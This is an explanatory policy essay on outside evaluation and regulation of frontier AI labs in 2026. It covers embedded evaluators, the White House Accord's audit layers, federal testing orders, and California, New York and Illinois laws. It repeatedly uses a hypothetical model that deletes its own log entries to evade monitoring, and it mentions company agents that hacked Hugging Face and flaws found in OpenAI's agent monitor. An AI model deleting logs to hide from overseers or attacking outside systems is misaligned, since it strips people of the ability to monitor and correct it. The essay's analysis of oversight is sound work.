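The developers also worry about conflicts of interest among the evaluators, whose staff may work with several competing labs or move to one of them. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for conflicts as well as security, and its rules for embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The security concerns have some basis. An organisation that holds secrets from every leading developer would be an attractive target for thieves, and METR disclosed in August that it had suffered two notable security incidents earlier in the year. In one of them, attackers stole a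 key for using public models.

### What inside access has produced so far

The most ambitious example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR combined this with its own tests, public documents and the findings of an embedded red-teaming exercise, in which evaluators try to defeat a company's safeguards.

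The report assesses companies rather than individual models, and METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for product launches. This addresses much of Apollo's objection to testing only finished models. The report's main weakness is that the public cannot check all the internal evidence behind METR's outside judgement. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

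A second METR assessment shows that evaluators with privileged access can still publicly disagree with the company that granted it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on additional material that Anthropic had not published, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, though it did not find that the risk was high. METR (2026) later published an updated review and said that it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along similar lines.

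The closest precedent for the new programmes is a pilot review at OpenAI that ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them, and they could not take their company-issued devices off the premises. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

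In three weeks, two people found real flaws in a system that OpenAI relied on, which is the strongest evidence that embedded evaluation is worth doing. But OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo and Transluce have since obtained the right to say when restrictions affect their conclusions, so OpenAI's terms improved between the summer and November, though they fell short of Altman's pledge.

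### Six people and a frontier laboratory

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does, so regulators station examiners inside it to notice dangerous behaviour early.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks Anthropic's programme compares poorly with bank supervision. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. Krell expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and to leave some important ones unread. He would still rather have the programme than not, and wants the number of evaluators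 to grow as models become more capable.

The Hugging Face investigation supports his concern about volume. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers spent six days on site and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. METR's team at Anthropic has more time, but it has a whole company to examine. The best approach for the team is to choose a few dangerous possibilities and examine them thoroughly, so its silence on other subjects should not reassure readers.

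More staff would not give METR the legal authority of a bank examiner. In the United States, federal examiners can inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agency can fine the bank, remove its executives or order it to stop an unsafe practice. The bank cannot reject a particular examiner or limit the examination to six weeks. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to provide it, and future management could decline to renew the arrangement.

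Some critics cited by Tom's Hardware conclude that only state regulation is adequate, and point to the conflicts of interest that private auditors have had in accounting. But government bank examiners' reports are normally confidential, so depositors may learn about a problem only when the bank fails. If METR found the hypothetical training run at Anthropic, it could warn the public but could not order the company to stop.

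## The White House Accord and voluntary government testing

METR works inside Anthropic under a private agreement, and OpenAI has a separate agreement with each of its assessors. On 29 September 2026, six companies made a broader promise to President Donald Trump by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and that day he told federal agencies to adopt it. The text is one page long, excluding the signatures.

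### Four layers of control

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack into systems unprompted.
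2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

In the hypothetical training run, the monitor that caught the model deleting log entries belongs to the first layer. The internal team would ask how often the monitor misses such behaviour and whether anyone acted on the alert. The external auditor, who has no career at the company to protect, would ask the same questions, and the committee would hear both sets of answers. The Accord is unusually broad because it covers training, whereas most official powers over AI begin at release. But it does not explicitly give anyone the power to stop the run. The National Law Review points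 out that the Accord also does not say what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

Banks, manufacturers, healthcare companies and listed companies divide responsibility in much the same way. The people who run a process also run its controls, internal auditors test those controls, an outside firm tests them again, and directors hear directly from the testers. Each layer makes up for a weakness in another. Engineers may overlook faults in a monitor they built. Internal auditors can find those faults but depend on the company for their jobs. Outside auditors are more independent but know less about the company. Directors can give orders to all the employees involved, though they rarely have time to examine evidence themselves.

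The Accord also resembles management-based regulation, because it leaves the technical details to the companies. But it has no regulator to judge each company's plan and penalise neglect. Coglianese and Lazer considered such a regulator essential when safety measures cost a firm more than they earn it.

### What an internal audit team would do

Stelling and colleagues found that frontier developers have promised little in writing about the second layer. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe what an internal audit team could examine and divide the work into three levels.

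| Level | What the auditors would examine | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests of dangerous capabilities reflect real behaviour, and whether filters block harmful answers | Fast, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards | High | Theft of the model's weights |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, security and incident response | More slowly | Medium | How dangerous the model is in the first place |
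| Governance | Who approves a release, how warnings reach the board, and whether the company follows its own safety framework | Slowest | Low | Technical controls that fail in practice |

The Hugging Face breach was largely a system-level failure. An auditor who tested the sandbox might have found the flaw, and one who traced a few old alerts from the monitor to the engineer might have found that nobody was responding to them.

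Governance audits are the cheapest because they rely mostly on interviews and documents, so a company that wanted to satisfy the Accord with little effort would probably start there and might go no further. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident-handling procedures but left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Attackers exploited them in 2017.

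In their design, a chief audit executive proposes a plan of audits, and the board approves it and receives the results directly. The auditors sit outside the product and safety teams, and their pay should not depend on shipping a model. That separation is hard to achieve because few people understand a frontier model's safeguards well enough to audit them, and many of those people helped build them. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before anyone audits their own former work.

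Hiring an outside firm to do the internal audit avoids that problem, but it means sharing the company's most dangerous secrets more widely, and the firm may also sell the company consulting services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent internal audit chief who brings in outside specialists and can keep the most sensitive material from them. Withholding that material can weaken the review. When METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models would commit sabotage, it relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect the underlying sensitive evidence.

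Timing is another difficulty. Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year, but frontier developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so three might appear between audits. Threats can also change within months. In August 2025 Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people were still closely directing its model. By November it had reported a state-sponsored campaign in which the AI did 80–90% of the work.

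Auditing everything more often would take engineers away from safety work to answer auditors' questions. Gomez and colleagues would keep annual audits for stable matters such as decision rights, and audit the fastest-moving risks every quarter or half-year after a serious incident. They also suggest unscheduled reviews that give limited assurance within six to eight weeks, and continuous automated checks. Even six weeks is too slow for someone who must decide about a training run tonight. Someone other than the internal auditors has to make such decisions, though the auditors can tell the board whether the company makes them well.

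### The December timetable

On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies (SpaceX attended for xAI, which it now owns) and set dates. A Reuters report carried by CNA (2026) quotes the White House's account of the dates.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for implementing internal controls, including controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
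| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies "agreed" to the December steps, but they only "will aim to" hold the committee meeting on time. They also have to hire an auditor up to a month before settling the standards for the controls. An auditor hired early could improve the standards, but would then be judging the company against rules the auditor helped write. None of the announced dates is for a finished audit.

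Four weeks is a short time to create an audit team. Gomez and colleagues report that Monzo, a British bank, began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI have a head start because they already have outside evaluators and board-level safety committees. OpenAI's committee belongs to the Foundation, so it is arguably more independent than a committee of the business's own directors. At Meta, Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes, so any director who defied him would need his support to be re-elected.

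### How financial audit deals with the gaps

The Accord does not define an independent auditor or set qualifications, methods or reporting requirements, and the government will not select or approve the auditors. The companies do not have to publish the results. A developer could therefore hire a friendly firm, choose what it tests and announce that the audit went well.

The auditing of American companies had a similar weakness until 2002, because the accounting profession largely supervised itself. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and about $27 million for other services, and it approved accounts that hid enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Firms must register with the board to audit listed companies. It sets auditing standards, inspects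 the largest firms every year, and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. The act also stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and made those companies' independent directors responsible for hiring the auditors.

Under those rules, a company cannot hire an unregistered firm to audit its accounts, and investors can read the auditor's opinion in the annual report. The auditor checks the accounts against detailed accounting principles that other companies also use. AI has no agreed equivalent, so two auditors could test different things at Google and Meta and both report that the controls work. Accenture both works for Anthropic and runs a joint business group with it, which is the kind of arrangement that Congress restricted after Enron.

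There is a reasonable case for not copying all of this yet. Accountants had decades of practice before Congress created the board, whereas people are still inventing tests for deceptive models. A compulsory standard written in 2026 might require companies to keep using bad tests. But this argument concerns the content of the tests, and doesn't justify letting auditors sell consulting to the companies they audit or withholding their conclusions from the public.

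The signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this could raise antitrust problems, since competitors would be agreeing on how to run their businesses. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A public standard-setter would reduce the antitrust risk because the companies would not be writing the rules among themselves.

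No federal agency supervises compliance with the Accord, and there is no penalty for breaking it. But a company that advertises its compliance while skipping the audit might be liable for deceiving the public. California is making a similar argument against OpenAI. The state has also enacted a process for validating AI auditors, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would include independent evaluation. The signatories accepted only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

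### For and against self-policing

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said he saw "tremendous self-policing" in the industry, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. His case for it is mainly economic, as AI investment has lifted the stock market and growth, and he does not want regulation to slow it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, made a security argument to the Wall Street Journal, saying that "the risk of not being first is high" because falling behind would make the country more vulnerable to its adversaries, while being first would help it deal with the dangers.

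The security argument has some force, because the United States cannot inspect a Chinese laboratory, and American developers' models can help find weaknesses in the country's computers before an enemy does. But Clayton's argument makes every delay look like a security risk, even one an auditor recommends for good reason. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company that was already at the frontier.

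Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California thinks the Accord tries to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia is sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing. He points to the recent hacking incidents and expects the consequences to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers, who now leave other people to bear the harm from unsafe decisions. Even Amodei said on the day he signed that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

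The companies were also already taking some of the promised steps, or had previously promised to, which makes the Accord's own effect hard to measure. The same was true of the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* describes a review by MIT Technology Review a year later, which found progress on adversarial testing, cybersecurity and insider threats, but more to do on reporting systems' capabilities publicly and giving outsiders a way to report problems. This pattern is not surprising, because a company benefits directly from better security, while public reporting mostly helps its critics. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises, and only some said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

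### The June order on testing before release

The Accord leaves testing to the companies and the auditors they choose. In an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump had already set up a separate way for the government to examine models. An earlier draft of the order had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, but the White House scrapped it in May, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*.

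The final order sets out a three-step process. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, decides this based on classified tests of the model's hacking abilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give officials access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

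The order's period of up to 30 days comes before a model's release to trusted partners, so officials may see the model earlier than suggested by summaries that place the period before public release. But the order sets no minimum, and a developer could offer only a couple of days.

Coverage depends only on a model's cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The model in the hypothetical run would not be covered just because it deleted its logs, although its focus on network connections might attract the NSA's attention if the developer asked for a test.

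Officials finished the detailed framework by the beginning of August and decided not to publish it. Only participating companies would see it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders don't know which models are covered, where the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Some secrecy is sensible, because a published hacking test would show attackers what the NSA worries about and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. Publishing the basic procedure or a count of the models tested seems less likely to help an attacker.

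Secrecy also affects the participating developers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the government will share its assessments with them only "as appropriate", has no deadline for responding, and gives them little opportunity to challenge a decision that their model is covered.

The order also tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers. This instruction, issued nearly six weeks before the Hugging Face attack, fits that case poorly because American computer-crime law generally requires intentional access, and OpenAI's staff apparently did not intend their agents to attack anyone.

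### The American and British testing institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has much more public experience of testing AI models than the NSA. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with it since 2024, renegotiated theirs. Meta, which signed the Accord, had no testing agreement with CAISI at that point. Microsoft had one but did not sign the Accord.

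The center may test models before and after release, in classified facilities if necessary. It focuses mainly on cyber, biological and chemical risks. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give the center versions with weaker safeguards or none.

Even so, the June order gives the center no decisions to make. Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work and need only consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), another law firm's analysis, suggests that the new framework may build on the center's existing evaluations. It would be wasteful not to use them.

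No law guarantees the center's existence, and politics has already affected who leads it. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as director after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his Anthropic equity to take the post. A rule against directors with recent industry ties would be defensible, but it would exclude many of the people who know how to test these models.

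Britain set up its own institute in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. It examines cyber, chemical and biological risks, tries to break models' safeguards, and studies whether models could escape human control. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The British institute is a research body within the science ministry and has no legal power to demand access to a model or delay its release. Like its American counterpart, it depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

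### What happens if a company declines

The June order does not require companies to submit models, so a company that declines faces no legal penalty. The order also expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance to release a model. According to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House said at the time that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, because government overreach on that scale would chill free speech and innovation. A company that takes part may still release its model after an alarming test result.

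Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The government is also a large customer, which gives it leverage. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge called the move "Orwellian". The dispute was not about testing, but other developers will have noticed how much pressure an administration can apply without any law on AI.

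This kind of pressure is a poor substitute for a rule. Officials can use it against a company that has annoyed them for some other reason and spare a reckless one they like. It is also weakest when a delay would hurt the company most, since the company may value a few weeks' lead over a rival more than the government's goodwill.

### The Super Intelligence Force

When he signed the Accord, Trump said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force under Clayton. Its three vice-chairs are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*.

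The Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting on the Force's charter. Members will review how companies report hacks, breaches and other incidents to the government, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers. The review is useful because Hugging Face had to tell OpenAI about OpenAI's own agents over the summer. But officials said that the Force would defer to industry as the main manager of the risks, and Trump has not said what powers it has. If the members need more time, the administration can extend their work or transfer it to a permanent agency.

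Clayton expects oversight to develop through dialogue, as risk models did in finance, where companies worked with the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. He chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020. The comparison supports stronger oversight than the Accord provides, because although banks build their own risk models, their supervisors can reject a model and can make the bank hold more capital.

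The report is due one day after the Accord's January deadlines. By then the Force should be able to say whether all six companies have hired an auditor and whether their board committees have met, but it will probably have few audit results to examine.

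## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California can fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, whereas a company that breaks the White House Accord faces no penalty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law that allows these fines, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the Accord. He described the law as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have since copied most of it.

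### What SB 53 requires

The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

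Most of SB 53's duties apply only to large developers. Smaller ones must still publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they don't face civil penalties if they fail to. A start-up with $400 million in revenue and a dangerous model would therefore face no fine under SB 53 for hiding an incident.

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The company decides what the framework says on each subject. One developer could set a strict threshold for dangerous hacking ability and another a lax one, and both would comply if they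 followed their published frameworks.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model evading control, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

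California's Office of Emergency Services receives the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. A developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing, but in New York and Illinois the state agency has to agree to the schedule.

The hypothetical model that deleted its log entries might have caused a critical safety incident. The definition covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deleting logs during ordinary training seems to count as this kind of deception. But the company's own staff would decide whether the risk had increased enough, and they could reasonably conclude that the model's behavior in a few hundred coding tasks had not made 50 deaths more likely. They could also argue that a half-trained model,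 which may not yet have passed 10^26 operations, is not a frontier model.

A developer that considers an event to be an incident has 15 days from discovery to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must instead tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The public will see little of this because the incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must report anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed to the governor and Legislature each year. This should give outsiders a first idea of how much developers have told the state.

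### When a company skips a safeguard it has promised

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that two engineers will review every serious alert from its monitoring system within 24 hours. It then moves those engineers to a product launch, and nobody reads the alerts for six weeks, though nothing goes wrong during that time.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, and he would have to prove the following:

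1. The company was a large frontier developer, which depends on its revenue and the computing power it used.
2. Its framework contained the promise during those six weeks, and the promise applied to this model.
3. The company did not carry out the reviews.

He would not have to prove that anyone was hurt, that the alerts were serious or that managers meant to break the promise. SB 53's good-faith exception covers only misleading statements, so a company that honestly believed the reviews were continuing has still failed to comply with its framework.

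A vaguer promise would be harder to enforce. A developer might also publish a modest framework for California and keep a more ambitious voluntary policy alongside it. SB 53's definition of a framework covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the state could argue that both documents are binding. The company would probably reply that only the one it published to comply with the law counts.

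Proving that nobody read the alerts is probably the hardest part, because the evidence is in the company's logs and staff records. SB 53 gives officials no right to inspect these. The attorney general would have to use a subpoena, and he has said that subpoenas produced little from OpenAI.

If the company also announced that it was reviewing every alert, the state could seek another penalty for a materially false statement about its compliance. Here the company would have a defence only if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who had never asked whether the reviews were happening might have made the statement in good faith but without a reasonable basis.

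Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not specify how to count violations. Six weeks of neglect could count as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or as 42 daily violations, with a maximum of $42 million. The penalty section provides only for monetary penalties, so the attorney general would need another law, such as the older ones behind California's suit against OpenAI, to make the company resume its reviews or stop using the model.

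The company could have avoided this by deleting the promise first, much as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. SB 53 only requires a company to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the state cannot reject the justification. Still, the duty to publish has some value because a company can no longer remove a safeguard quietly.

### Protection for employees

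The state's best chance of learning about the unread alerts is probably a report from an employee. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include the two engineers who used to review the alerts. It might not protect a colleague on the product launch who heard about the problem, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations.

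A protected employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. She can therefore report a danger even when the company has broken no law, which addresses one of the main complaints in the 2024 letter from AI company employees. But these protections do not cover telling a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR, so they are narrower than the letter's signatories wanted.

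If she uses the company's anonymous internal channel instead, the company must update her monthly and quarterly share the reports with its officers and directors, except any she has accused.

If the company fires her, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the firing. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway. A court can intervene before trial and must consider whether the firing would discourage her colleagues from speaking up. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers.

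Illinois copied the ban on retaliation and the anonymous channel, but not the special burden of proof or the rule on legal fees. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a renegotiated version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. The final version adopted California's test for which models it covers and replaced much of the remaining text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

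Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel. In remarks reported by the Daily Herald, he said that governments had built safeguards so that people could trust those technologies, rather than banning them or leaving them alone.

The following comparison uses the enacted text of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

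| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Framework | How the company "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same subjects | As in California |
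| Critical incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Registration with the state | Not required | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
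| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

A large developer must be registered to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois. To register, a company mainly has to identify itself, its major owners and its contact people. The requirement is a little like a licence, but neither law lets the agency refuse to register a company because its model is dangerous. Registered companies must also share the cost of administering the law, which could help the agencies hire experts without competing for money in the state budget.

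Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have effectively created a national standard, because frontier developers will operate in these states as well as nationwide. This seems right in practice, since a developer has little reason to write three frameworks, and once it has reported an incident to New York within 72 hours, it gains almost nothing from waiting the extra 12 days that California allows.

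The three laws share a weakness in how they define a critical safety incident. The definitions are almost identical, so if New York and Illinois interpret theirs as California did, an attack like the one on Hugging Face would not be reportable in any of the three states.

### The audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire one every year to check whether it has published a proper framework, followed it and met the act's other transparency duties. The auditor must have access to experts in the safety of frontier models. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result.

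The act does not define "financial interest". Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic might disqualify it from auditing Anthropic under this rule. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, so it would be less likely to be disqualified.

The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on company premises, without taking notes or copies. In the example of the unread alerts, the auditor could compare the promise with the alert records and would probably find six weeks of missing reviews. But an annual audit might not find them until months after the engineers had returned to their old jobs.

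The auditor then writes a report on any material deviations, the company's internal controls and the audit's methods. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state. The company itself makes the redactions to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must describe and justify them as far as it safely can. The act gives officials no express right to the full report. Illinois could therefore learn that a developer had departed from its framework without learning exactly how, though the attorney general would know where to begin an inquiry.

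The auditor checks whether the company complies with its own framework and the act, so a developer that follows a lax framework can pass. The act also requires auditors to use "generally accepted auditing standards", which do not yet exist for frontier AI.

### What California's verifiers can certify

Illinois requires audits but leaves the choice of auditor to the company. On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires frontier developers to hire one.

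AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. These audits assess the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has auditors provide their certifications, their methods and the basis for any accuracy claims they make. It does not require them to pass an exam, and the registry must state that California does not endorse them.

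The rules on independence are more demanding. An auditor may not have a relationship with the company that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's judgement, and may not assess a system it helped to build. It also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. Accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

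An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bans them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could accept a job there days after signing a favourable report.

SB 813 adds a more selective category, the independent verification organisation. This is an auditor that the Government Operations Agency has recognised as an expert in assessing AI risks and choosing how to assess them. By 1 January 2028, the agency must decide how to approve these organisations and when to suspend them. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider each applicant's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence.

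California will therefore certify verifiers rather than models. A verifier can publish its opinion of a model, but that opinion is not a state safety certificate, and developers do not need it to train or release a model.

SB 813 also gives the developer little legal protection. If a hospital sues after a model helps someone attack its network, the developer can tell the court that an auditor examined the model under a standard identified through the law. That fact is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the hospital can still win. Failing to meet such a standard does not by itself make a developer liable.

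*California Senate Bill SB813*, a summary by the bill tracker LegiPlex, describes an earlier version of the bill with a legal presumption that might have protected developers when certified models led to lawsuits. By January 2026 the bill would have created a state AI commission, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The commission would have set both minimum compliance standards and more advanced safety standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law has no commission, presumption or two-level system of standards.

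Without the presumption, a careless developer can't use a certificate to escape a lawsuit. But developers also have less reason to pay for verification that the law does not require. The Illinois mandate may create much of the demand for the auditors that California approves.

### Expertise, speed and lenient auditors

Supporters of private verifiers point to the government's shortage of experts. They argue that a specialist organisation can pay more than a state agency and can revise its tests when a new model makes them obsolete, without waiting for a new regulation. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, also argued that California had to act because the federal government was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

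Verification still costs the state money. In 2025 the Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Checking auditors also takes expertise, though probably less than assessing every frontier model directly.

The strongest argument on the other side is that developers can choose their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into bonds paid rating agencies to grade them, and could hire a different agency if they disliked the grade. The agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later collapsed. Verifiers will have similar incentives, and because they have only about a dozen large developers as possible clients, losing even one could seriously hurt their business.

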